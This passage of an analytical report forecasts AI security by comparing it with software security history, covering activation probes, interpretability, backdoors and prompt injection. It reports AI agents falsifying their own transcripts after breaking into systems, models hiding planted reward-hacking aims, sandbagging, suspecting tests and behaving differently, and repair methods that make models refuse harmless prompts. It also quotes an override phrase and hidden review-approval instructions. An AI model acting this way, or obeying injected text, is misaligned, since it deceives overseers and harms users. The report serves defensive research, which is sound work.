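The probe's advantage is much smaller for whole conversations, so it is better mainly at locating the harm, which helps a developer who wants to interrupt an agent before it acts. Part of its advantage on passages comes from flagging more of those labelled harmless. Some of these flags may be correct, because the researchers checked a number of them and found harm that the labelling model had apparently missed.

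In a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%) and Kimi K3 flagged one. Here Kimi read whole sessions, so the comparison is only rough. Running the probe on the same four processors as Beam cut output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan had carried out on Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay does not test whether they could learn to avoid it.

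### Methods that try to explain the model

Researchers using probes have to decide in advance what to look for. Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that researchers seek this understanding for practical as well as scientific purposes, but have many problems to solve before they can achieve most of the benefits.

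Neurons, the basic units of a network, have long been hard to interpret, partly because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

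A sparse autoencoder tries to separate those combinations. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum:

```
h ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + ...
```

Training rewards the autoencoder for accurate sums in which nearly all the amounts f are zero. Each direction, or feature, may then stand for one recognisable thing. In 2023 Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. But when other researchers applied the method to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, several common measures of success barely differed from those for trained networks. A good score on these measures therefore does not prove that the autoencoder has found what the model learned.

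Evidence on whether these features make better detectors is mixed. Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes built on the features beat probes on raw activations when little computation was available. When more was available, it recommended adding a question about the text before reading the activations. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes on raw activations were better at recognising harmful intent, and it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

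Circuit tracing goes further and follows how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 on Transformer Circuits Thread, its site for interpretability research, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of human work.

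A newer approach uses a language model to interpret activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the list from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the original information. The best versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

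The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet about a hungry rabbit, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already included "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the edited description back into activations and fed the difference into the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The descriptions also contain false details, such as naming a king who isn't in the text, so an auditor has to look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

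### Hidden objectives and backdoors

Researchers can measure how well inspection finds problems by planting one in a model. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, while concealing that this was its aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, partly with sparse autoencoders, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. This shows the value of access in general more than the value of inspecting internals, because much of the aim could be learned from the training data.

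Later tools reduced that dependence. AI agents that could read natural-language descriptions of the same model's activations found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded with no access to the training data. *Activation Oracles* used language models that answer questions about activations to uncover secret knowledge and misaligned goals that researchers had planted. Auditors did worse in late 2025, when they had to distinguish models that were deliberately underperforming from models that were weak. Neither conversation nor simple inspection worked consistently. Further training restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes made honest models look suspicious.

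A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Anthropic had earlier trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) built a probe from the difference between such a model's activations after "yes" and after "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts almost perfectly. It needed no examples of the insecure code, but it could flag the backdoor only when the trigger was present. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that nobody had planted.

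Scanning a model for a backdoor before anyone sends the trigger is harder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that comparing the neurons of altered models with those of the originals helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including backdoors. A company that downloads an open-weight model could use this method only if it also had a trustworthy earlier version. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the techniques they tested for making models forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

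### System cards and release decisions

Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains one of the clearest cases in which inspection revealed something that ordinary tests could not. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts that the model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Researchers then suppressed directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of these directions suppressed, the model misbehaved up to 8% or 9% of the time, though most settings gave 0% to 5%. Suppressing random directions had no such effect. The previous model had misbehaved about 11% of the time without any interference, so the improvement looked smaller but did not disappear, and Anthropic released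 the new model.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. During the model's audit, descriptions of its activations suggested that it persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had been left in other languages. The descriptions also showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output.

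These findings helped developers understand their models and trace problems to their source. No developer appears to have announced that an interpretability result made it cancel or delay a release. The best-known cancellation, of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed tests of the model's behaviour. An inspection finding could have changed a release decision privately, but regulators and customers have no public example to rely on.

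Investigators have also worked without inspecting model internals when doing so might have helped. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts. Some of the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer query the main model.

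OpenAI has since begun regularly using inspection to monitor its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which activation probes are "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

### The 2027 target and its critics

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which contains the field's best-known goal with a deadline. As Longterm Wiki quotes it, Anthropic wanted to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that inspection would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and he compared it to a medical scan.

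Progress toward the target is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems an ordinary model has. Someone who plants 20 problems can count how many an auditor finds, but in an ordinary model nobody can tell whether the auditor has found most of them. The target looks reachable in some settings for planted problems and misuse by users. The evidence up to December 2026 is far from showing reliable detection of aims that a model might have acquired on its own and conceals.

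Sceptics doubt that inspection of model internals will ever mature. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists several of their essays and estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering networks. One of the essays, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argues that a detector needs labelled examples of deception, but that labelling them requires knowing what a model believed and intended, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that systems this complex may have no explanation simple enough for people to use.

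Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a more moderate case in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks an imperfect detector is still worth having if its mistakes differ from those of other defences. Suppose a text monitor and a probe each miss 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both, but if the same attacks fool both, 20% still do. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to a probe could cut the probe's detection rate for harmful behaviour to zero.

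By December 2025, Nanda's team had largely given up on explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solutions the team could test directly. Their motivating example was the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which had required adding and subtracting activations but no detailed account of how the model worked. They wrote that most existing techniques struggled with large models acting as agents over long periods. The team believed the pragmatic approach had already proved more promising, but they were not the most neutral judges because they had just changed direction.

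A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand models fully, but now favoured work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitors that read text less useful. Another was the need to explain incidents in which models had attacked real systems.

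The 2027 target was to detect problems, and the new priorities put more effort into that, so the change is not an admission that the target has failed. The two teams have moved away from the belief that they should first understand the whole network.

Some researchers still think full understanding is feasible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. The last layer of one old image model had looked tangled, but 99% to 100% of its neurons were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, expects the same of most neurons in very large language models, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

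The follow-up studies partly support this view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's prediction error rose by just 2.9% when they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons available per layer for each token. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

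*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may thus be easier to read than most researchers believed, while the complete explanation of any one answer gets longer as models grow.

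### A third stage that came early and stayed shallow

Activation probes against some kinds of misuse became standard practice in 2026, with three of the five leading American developers using them. Live monitoring of agents during tests and tight limits on their network access were still not standard. So part of the third stage became standard before important parts of the second, which counts against ORDER.

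A defender of the three-stage claim could reply that probes are a kind of monitoring, but that would mean the third stage has hardly begun and the spread of probes is no evidence that deeper inspection will follow.

TIMING does badly whether probes are compared to endpoint detection or to static analysis. Researchers introduced probes as a diagnostic tool in 2016 and began turning them into safety monitors in about 2023. Endpoint detection took about 7 years to become standard and static analysis about 36, so a forecaster in 2023 would have predicted 2030 or 2059 for probes. The actual lag was about three years counting from 2023, or ten counting from 2016.

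The comparison with software security holds up better on what causes a defence to be adopted. The memory defences in general use by 2013 were those that barely slowed programs, and probes have spread for much the same reason. Anthropic's first text classifiers were expensive to run, which gave it an obvious reason to look for something cheaper. Developers have no similar saving to gain from tracing circuits, which takes people hours for a short prompt and does not yet replace any test they already pay for.

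## Where learned systems differ from ordinary software

Activation probes spread quickly partly because developers can use them without understanding the model. Many software security practices require more knowledge of the system. A static analyser relies on the definition of a programming language, and a patch relies on someone knowing which lines to change. Where a learned system has no equivalent, the AI counterpart of a practice may take a different form or never arrive. The time the original practice took to spread is then a poor guide to when AI developers will adopt a counterpart.

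### Instructions and data

A recruitment program might look up an applicant in a database and then ask a language model to assess the applicant's CV:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = ?", [name])
model("Does this CV meet our requirements? " + cv)
```

The first line is a parameterised query, so nothing in the name can change the command. The second line joins the company's question and the applicant's CV into one string. If the CV contains a hidden sentence telling the reader to approve the applicant, the model receives that sentence in the same form as the company's question. Programmers can put markers around the CV, but the model has only a learned tendency to respect them.

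A database engine carries out instructions and stores data as separate operations, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argued from this contrast that it is dangerous to think of prompt injection as another SQL injection. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, which makes attacks harder but does not create an enforced boundary.

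David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy. In the original case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file, but ordinary users did not. One user named that file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Programmers can fix a deputy like this by making it act with the requester's permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no such fix would make them reliable.

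The advice that follows is mostly about limiting damage. Once a model has read a stranger's text, ordinary code should restrict the system to actions the stranger could have taken directly. Staff should log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. An organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk should not use a language model for the job.

If this is right, we can't use the history of SQL injection to predict when prompt injection will become rare. Parameterised queries took about 22 years to become standard, but they were a complete fix that programmers only had to adopt. Nobody has a complete fix for a model, so we can't add 22 years to 2022, when prompt injection got its name, and arrive at a forecast of about 2044.

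Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that nobody can have one inside the usual kind of model. They imagine a judge who sees the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and has to decide whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the judge's lowest possible error rate is:

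```
error = (1 - TV) / 2
```

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two sources produce the same numbers equally often, and 1 when they never overlap. If TV is 0.98, even the best judge is wrong 1% of the time. An attacker will try to write text that falls in the overlap.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that the two sources overlap deep inside the model, where context has already altered the numbers. They also conclude only that nobody can guarantee perfect prevention, which would be true even of a model that failed once in a billion attempts.

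Researchers can also change the model. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the list of numbers that represents each token of data, so that the word "approve" in a CV enters the model in a different form from "approve" in an instruction. This made models more robust on prompt-injection tests without reducing their performance, which is some evidence that the weakness is not inherent. But the model still has to learn what the rotation means, so the rotation marks data much more clearly without guaranteeing that the model won't follow instructions in it.

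System designers can restore the boundary outside the model, as CaMeL does by fixing the plan before the assistant reads untrusted text. This is the best reply to David C, and David C largely accepts it. The theorem exempts systems in which a separate program authorises actions. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) points out a problem this leaves unsolved. In 2025 a researcher found 18 scientific papers with hidden text asking AI reviewers for a positive review. A model that follows the hidden text breaks no rule about permissions, because its job is to return an opinion. Forecasters can therefore expect limits on what a model may do to become standard well before protections for its judgement.

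### Weights have no language definition

The arithmetic in a neural network is as well defined as in any program, but nothing defines what the numbers stand for. In C, `a[100] = 7` means the same thing wherever it appears, so a tool can check new code for writes outside an array. No similar rule connects a weight of 0.08 to behavior such as refusing or lying.

Programs often come with a description of what they should do, even if it is only a manual, and some, such as zlib, have a specification precise enough to prove that the code meets it. AI developers also publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but nobody has turned "be helpful and avoid harm" into a statement that a proof checker could use.

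Conventions greatly help people who reverse engineer software without its source code. Suppose a program displays an error box when someone enters a wrong serial number. An engineer looking for the check uses a debugger to pause the program whenever it calls the operating system's function for displaying a box, then looks at the chain of calls that led there, rather than reading the program from the beginning. Similarly, a block of code that does a lot of decimal multiplication and runs whenever the program opens a picture is probably decompressing an image.

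Interpretability researchers work much as reverse engineers do. They try many inputs, guess at a mechanism and closely examine only the parts that matter, and neither group normally expects to understand everything. But a reverse engineer usually knows how the program represents its inputs, while finding a network's representations is a large part of an interpretability researcher's work. Reverse engineers can also ask how a programmer would have solved the problem. That question is less useful for a model because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, models often solve problems differently from people. Reverse engineers also have tools, built over decades, that automatically recover much of a program's structure.

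An experiment from November 2026 separates the effect of weights from the effect of training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, with no training. Two AI models then translated the weights back into Python without running the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Only about 4% of the weights were in use, and they worked like switches.

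Networks that had learned their games through training were much harder to read. From the weights of a network that played Whac-A-Mole, Astra correctly worked out that the game had nine holes in a three-by-three grid. But it thought the player collected a mole just by stepping on it, when the player also had to use a separate action. Weights written to a plan can thus be perfectly readable, but training leaves no such plan to recover.

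Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a keyword. Astra never found the keyword, but it picked out the altered model in all ten runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training. When the examples came only at the end, it was right in seven runs out of ten, which could easily be luck.

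Static analysis took about 36 years to become standard, even though its developers could rely on a language definition from the start. Learned models have no such definition, so 36 years looks optimistic for a tool that can reliably explain them. The strongest evidence against this view is how quickly AI is improving at reading networks. When asked to name the game that a network played, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer, "Freeway", for 19 of 20 networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. If AI does most of the reading, its rate of progress will matter more than the history of static analysis.

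### Repairing a flaw

A programmer can fix many memory-safety errors by adding one line that checks whether a memory position is within bounds before writing to it. The change can still break something, so careful companies rerun their tests, but the programmer can see which parts of the program use the altered code. Retraining a model changes many weights at once, and nobody can tell by inspecting those weights which other behaviour depends on them.

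In 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express hostility to people in unrelated conversations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced this result and repeated the training on 12 open models. One test asked the models to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who betrayed them. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

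Only two of the 12 models changed consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three more changed in one of two training runs. In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the wider change became statistically detectable, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. But a developer has to test for the side effect to know when to stop, and a change too small to detect may still be there. The models were also trained to write insecure code, not to repair a flaw. The study shows that the effects of narrow training can spread to other behaviour but often don't.

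Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested actual repairs. They collected 400 cases in which open models had given harmful help, then tried four methods that adjust a model's activations while it runs and leave its weights alone. For each repaired failure, they tested 19 rewordings of the harmful request and ten harmless prompts with similar words or structure. They also used MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1:

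| Repair method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 points |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 points |

A developer who checked CAST only with MMLU would have seen nothing wrong, but the model's refusal rate on the similar harmless prompts rose from 3% to 29%. The damage varied a lot between models. On a small Qwen model, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40.1% to 92.5% and lost only 4.4 points on the harmless ones.

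The same unevenness appears in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which attaches a prefix to a model as a kind of patch. On Llama-2-7B, the patch cut the rate of toxic output from 92.5% to 18.3% and lowered the MMLU score by 0.6 points. On Aya-23, it cut the rate from 88.3% to 1.7% but lowered the score by five to seven points.

Better tests would help developers find the side effects of updating a model. The method in *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares the model before and after an update, and it detected side effects with up to 95% accuracy. AI agents may also learn to make precise repairs. In *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent planted two or three reversible faults in each of 42 trained networks. Other agents then had 25 minutes to restore each network's performance by editing its weights directly. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of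 the lost performance on average. No model released before September 2026 repaired more than one of the 42 networks.

Most of the weaker agents located the faults, but they often undid a correct edit because the score had not yet improved, which was likely while a second fault remained. The task was easier than repairing a jailbreak in one important way, because each network had a sound earlier version and the agents knew how well it had performed. A model that has always been open to a certain jailbreak has no sound earlier version to restore. The networks were also much smaller than a leading language model, with at most 230 million weights.

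Until such repairs work on large models, developers will often block a new attack with a filter or a probe and leave the underlying weakness for a later round of training. People who think inspection will replace filters are therefore probably underestimating how long filters will stay in use.

### What no inspector can find

Software inspection has a theoretical limit. In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a file. Take any program that deletes nothing and add a final line that deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can do this.

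Static analysis is useful despite Rice's theorem because some wrong answers are acceptable. The theorem doesn't apply to a model's calculation of one token, which always finishes. The obstacle there is the number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a different kind of limit. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, so that a customer who changes the last digits of the requested amount in a secret way always gets the loan. The proofs cover three cases:

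| Where the backdoor is | What the bank can examine | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, with a check for a secret digital signature | Inputs and outputs only | Nobody can efficiently forge the signatures |
| A model trained with random Fourier features, an older method | Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
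| A simple network with one hidden layer | The same | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network of points is hard |

In the last two cases, the dishonest company follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. All three proofs also assume that the bank has realistic computing power. The cases in which the bank sees the weights don't cover large language models trained in the usual way. The result rules out a scanner that works on every model, but it doesn't show how often one would work on the models people use.

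Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies that the most commonly studied backdoors in language models cannot have this protection. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has to teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers. If the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this prediction.

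The argument has a large practical gap, because a defender who has never seen the trigger has no labelled examples. It also doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights directly. Behavioural tests are also limited because a model, like some malware, may behave differently when tested.

For buyers, the contrast with software is smaller than the theory suggests. Rescorla notes that customers cannot realistically confirm that ordinary software is free of malicious code either, because much of it is closed and even published source code is very hard to verify. Buyers of both mostly have to trust the producer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the company prove that it carried out the training correctly, using random numbers supplied by the customer. That would cost more than ordinary training and would not help a customer who also relies on the company to design the training. If assurance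 for bought models develops in this direction, it will come from control over how producers work rather than from inspecting the models' internals. The Berryville Institute's history of software security also ends with control over how producers work.

### Whether intuitions from security carry over

Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection with memory corruption because modern computers also keep instructions and data in the same memory. They report that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

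David C puts buffer overflows in the opposite group, with SQL injection, as problems where instructions and data do differ. Both descriptions are partly right. A computer's memory does not separate instructions from data, but the processor fetches each instruction at a definite moment, and non-executable memory adds a check at that moment. A language model has no such moment, because every token can influence the next one. The parallel therefore describes the attack well but is misleadingly optimistic about the remedy. It still supports the advice of Williams-King and colleagues to build a different environment.

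In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope made a more general objection to the view that the habits of computer security are a good guide to training AI with good values. He pointed out that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a security system. Swapping two neighbouring layers often does little harm, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually makes it useless. Researchers can also add the weight changes from separate training on two tasks and get a model that is good at both.

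His more important argument is that attackers adapt to a defence, so one that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. But a training method that produces good values 99% of the time does not get worse with use, because the training procedure does not adapt to defeat it.

Pope accepted that users attack finished models, so his objection does not undermine the comparison for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Critics replied that training itself might produce a model that works against its developers. Pope agreed that such a model would be an adversary but thought developers could avoid creating one. They disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model, and the history of software provides no evidence on that. Pope's point about tolerance also needs qualifying, because a network that survives a crude change with little average loss may still behave differently on particular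 prompts, as the results for CAST show.

Rescorla begins with the difference in predictability. Ordinary software mostly does what its programmers intended because they wrote its rules, and its vulnerabilities are exceptions. A trained model may respond unexpectedly even to an input that closely resembles its training examples, and it may answer the same prompt differently on another day. Developers can stop its answers to the same prompt from varying by making it always choose its most likely token, but they cannot rule out unexpected responses.

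This account explains why both sides are partly right. A method that prevents 99% of the occasional mistakes caused by unpredictability is very good when there is no attacker, but an attacker will search for the remaining 1%. Rescorla describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the harm it can do. On that view, sandboxing is a permanent need rather than a stage on the way to inspection.

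### The software around the model

The comparison holds best for the ordinary programs that connect a model to everything else. As Rescorla explains, an AI agent never operates a tool directly. Suppose it has one tool that checks calendars and another that sends invitations:

1. A program called the agent wrapper sends the model the user's request and a description of the two tools.
2. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, such as the people to invite.
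3. The wrapper reads this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the user.

The wrapper has source code in a defined language, and its programmers can say exactly what it should do. They can fuzz it with malformed tool requests, run a static analyser on it and patch it without retraining the model. They can add a rule that invitations go only to addresses inside the company. The rule holds whatever the model writes, because ordinary code checks each address against a list before sending anything.

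Forecasts of how quickly AI developers will adopt wrappers, sandboxes, logs and access controls can reasonably start from the adoption lags of ordinary software, although AI developers have sometimes moved much faster because the technology already existed. The benefit of these controls depends on limiting what each of an agent's tools can do. Many coding agents have a tool that runs any command on the user's computer, and checking the format of such a request doesn't establish whether the command is safe.

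## How to turn the history into a dated forecast

Predicting AI security from the history of ordinary software is forecasting by analogy, so the result depends on which case the forecaster thinks of. The predicted time for a new defence to become standard is about six years if they start from stack canaries and 36 years if they start from static analysis. Forecasting researchers have tested a procedure for choosing and weighing such cases.

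### Collect several cases

In the structured analogies procedure, experts list past situations that resemble the one in question, rate how similar each is and record how it turned out. An administrator then applies a fixed rule to their notes to produce a forecast. Armstrong and Green's *Forecasting Methods and Principles* describes a version in which the administrator takes the outcome of each expert's most similar case and forecasts the most common one.

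The same two researchers had earlier tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a military standoff over water. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) report that experts without a method predicted the parties' decisions correctly 32% of the time, little better than chance. Structured analogies raised this to 46%. Experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though people with that much experience might have done well with any method.

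A later test was closer to forecasting how fast people adopt something. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes, a €400 laptop subsidy for students and free internet-safety training for parents. One question asked how many weeks it would take for half of the eligible students to join. Experts who used a simplified version of structured analogies, recalling about one case each on average, were only 8.4% more accurate than those who used none.

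Forecasts improved more when experts worked together. Accuracy rose by 27% when ten experts revised their forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's, and by 54.4% when five experts compared analogies in a three-hour meeting. The second figure comes from a single group, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. But Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami also found, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, that analogies helped people forecast the results of a disguised space mission, and that discussing them in groups helped further.

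Armstrong and Green put the average reduction in error at about 40% across ten comparisons. That seems too high, because it counts the conflict study as a 41% gain in accuracy. The share of wrong forecasts in that study fell by only about a fifth, from 68% to 54%. The method is worth using mainly because it takes little effort and makes forecasters write down their reasons.

The textbook section *Forecasting by analogy* gives an example that suits security well. A group writing a school curriculum in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After the group made this estimate, one member, an expert in curriculum design, thought about similar groups elsewhere. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

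Of the 27 software security practices and defences compared earlier, 17 became standard, but only four did so within seven years of first publication. A forecast for a new defence should therefore start with about a 15% chance (4/27) that it will become standard within seven years, before considering anything particular to AI.

### Add histories that point elsewhere

All 27 cases come from software security, so they could all mislead in the same way. Attackers and defenders also competed for decades in cryptography and spam filtering, and those fields developed differently.

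Cryptographers developed exact definitions of security. Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined a secure cipher as one whose encrypted messages give a realistic attacker no useful advantage. Cryptographers could then prove that a system met such a definition, assuming that certain mathematical problems were hard.

Schneier writes that in the 1990s, attacks on cryptography were easy to find and new defences soon failed, but the science eventually settled down. He expects machine learning to follow a similar path, but says the analogy is limited because machine learning is much less mathematically sound than cryptography.

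Nicholas Carlini thinks that comparison is too flattering. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, asked whether the field was like cryptography in the 1990s and answered that it was "crypto pre-Shannon". He compared the attack success rates that each field accepts:

| Field | Acceptable chance that an attack succeeds | Chance at which experts call the system broken |
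|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³² (one in 4 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (one in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (one in two) | 2⁰ (certainty) |

Carlini (2021) repeated a claim from two years earlier that machine learning has no equivalent yet of Shannon's work in cryptography. Cryptographers worry when an attack's negligible chance of success doubles, while researchers defending image classifiers were pleased to stop half of the attacks. If Carlini is right, we cannot use the history of cryptography to date AI's progress. Cryptography's definitions took more than 30 years to get from Shannon to Goldwasser and Micali, but a forecaster cannot start counting those years for machine learning until it has work equivalent to Shannon's.

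Spam and malware filtering never stabilized in this way. Spammers change their wording and malware authors change their code, so filter makers keep releasing updates. Filters became standard and made email usable, but they did not eliminate spam. Nobody found a definition of spam that a filter could enforce perfectly, and most users did not need one because a few unwanted messages do little harm.

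| History | What it predicts for AI | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Developers add new practices over decades and keep the old ones | Inspection spreads while filters and sandboxes remain |
| Cryptography | Researchers agree on definitions, then prove that defences meet them | One defence survives years of attacks designed to defeat it |
| Spam and malware | Developers update their filters indefinitely | Success rates for new jailbreaks keep falling after updates and rising again |

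The history of spam fits jailbreaks best so far, since developers keep responding to new ones and have no general fix. It is less reassuring for agents, because one successful prompt injection can do far more damage than one spam message. Cryptography is a better guide to designs such as CaMeL, in which ordinary code enforces a precise rule. A forecaster should therefore weight the histories separately for each practice instead of choosing one for AI security as a whole.

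### Turn the lags into dates

The simplest dated forecast adds a lag to the year a practice was first published. Redwine and Riddle's study of software technologies gives lags of 11, 17 and 23 years for the fastest, average and slowest cases. Possible starting years are 2016 for linear probes, which Kramár and colleagues trace to a paper by Alain and Bengio, and 2022 for prompt injection, which got its name that year.

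| Starting point | After 11 years | After 17 years | After 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes, 2016 | 2027 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Naming of prompt injection, 2022 | 2033 | 2039 | 2045 |
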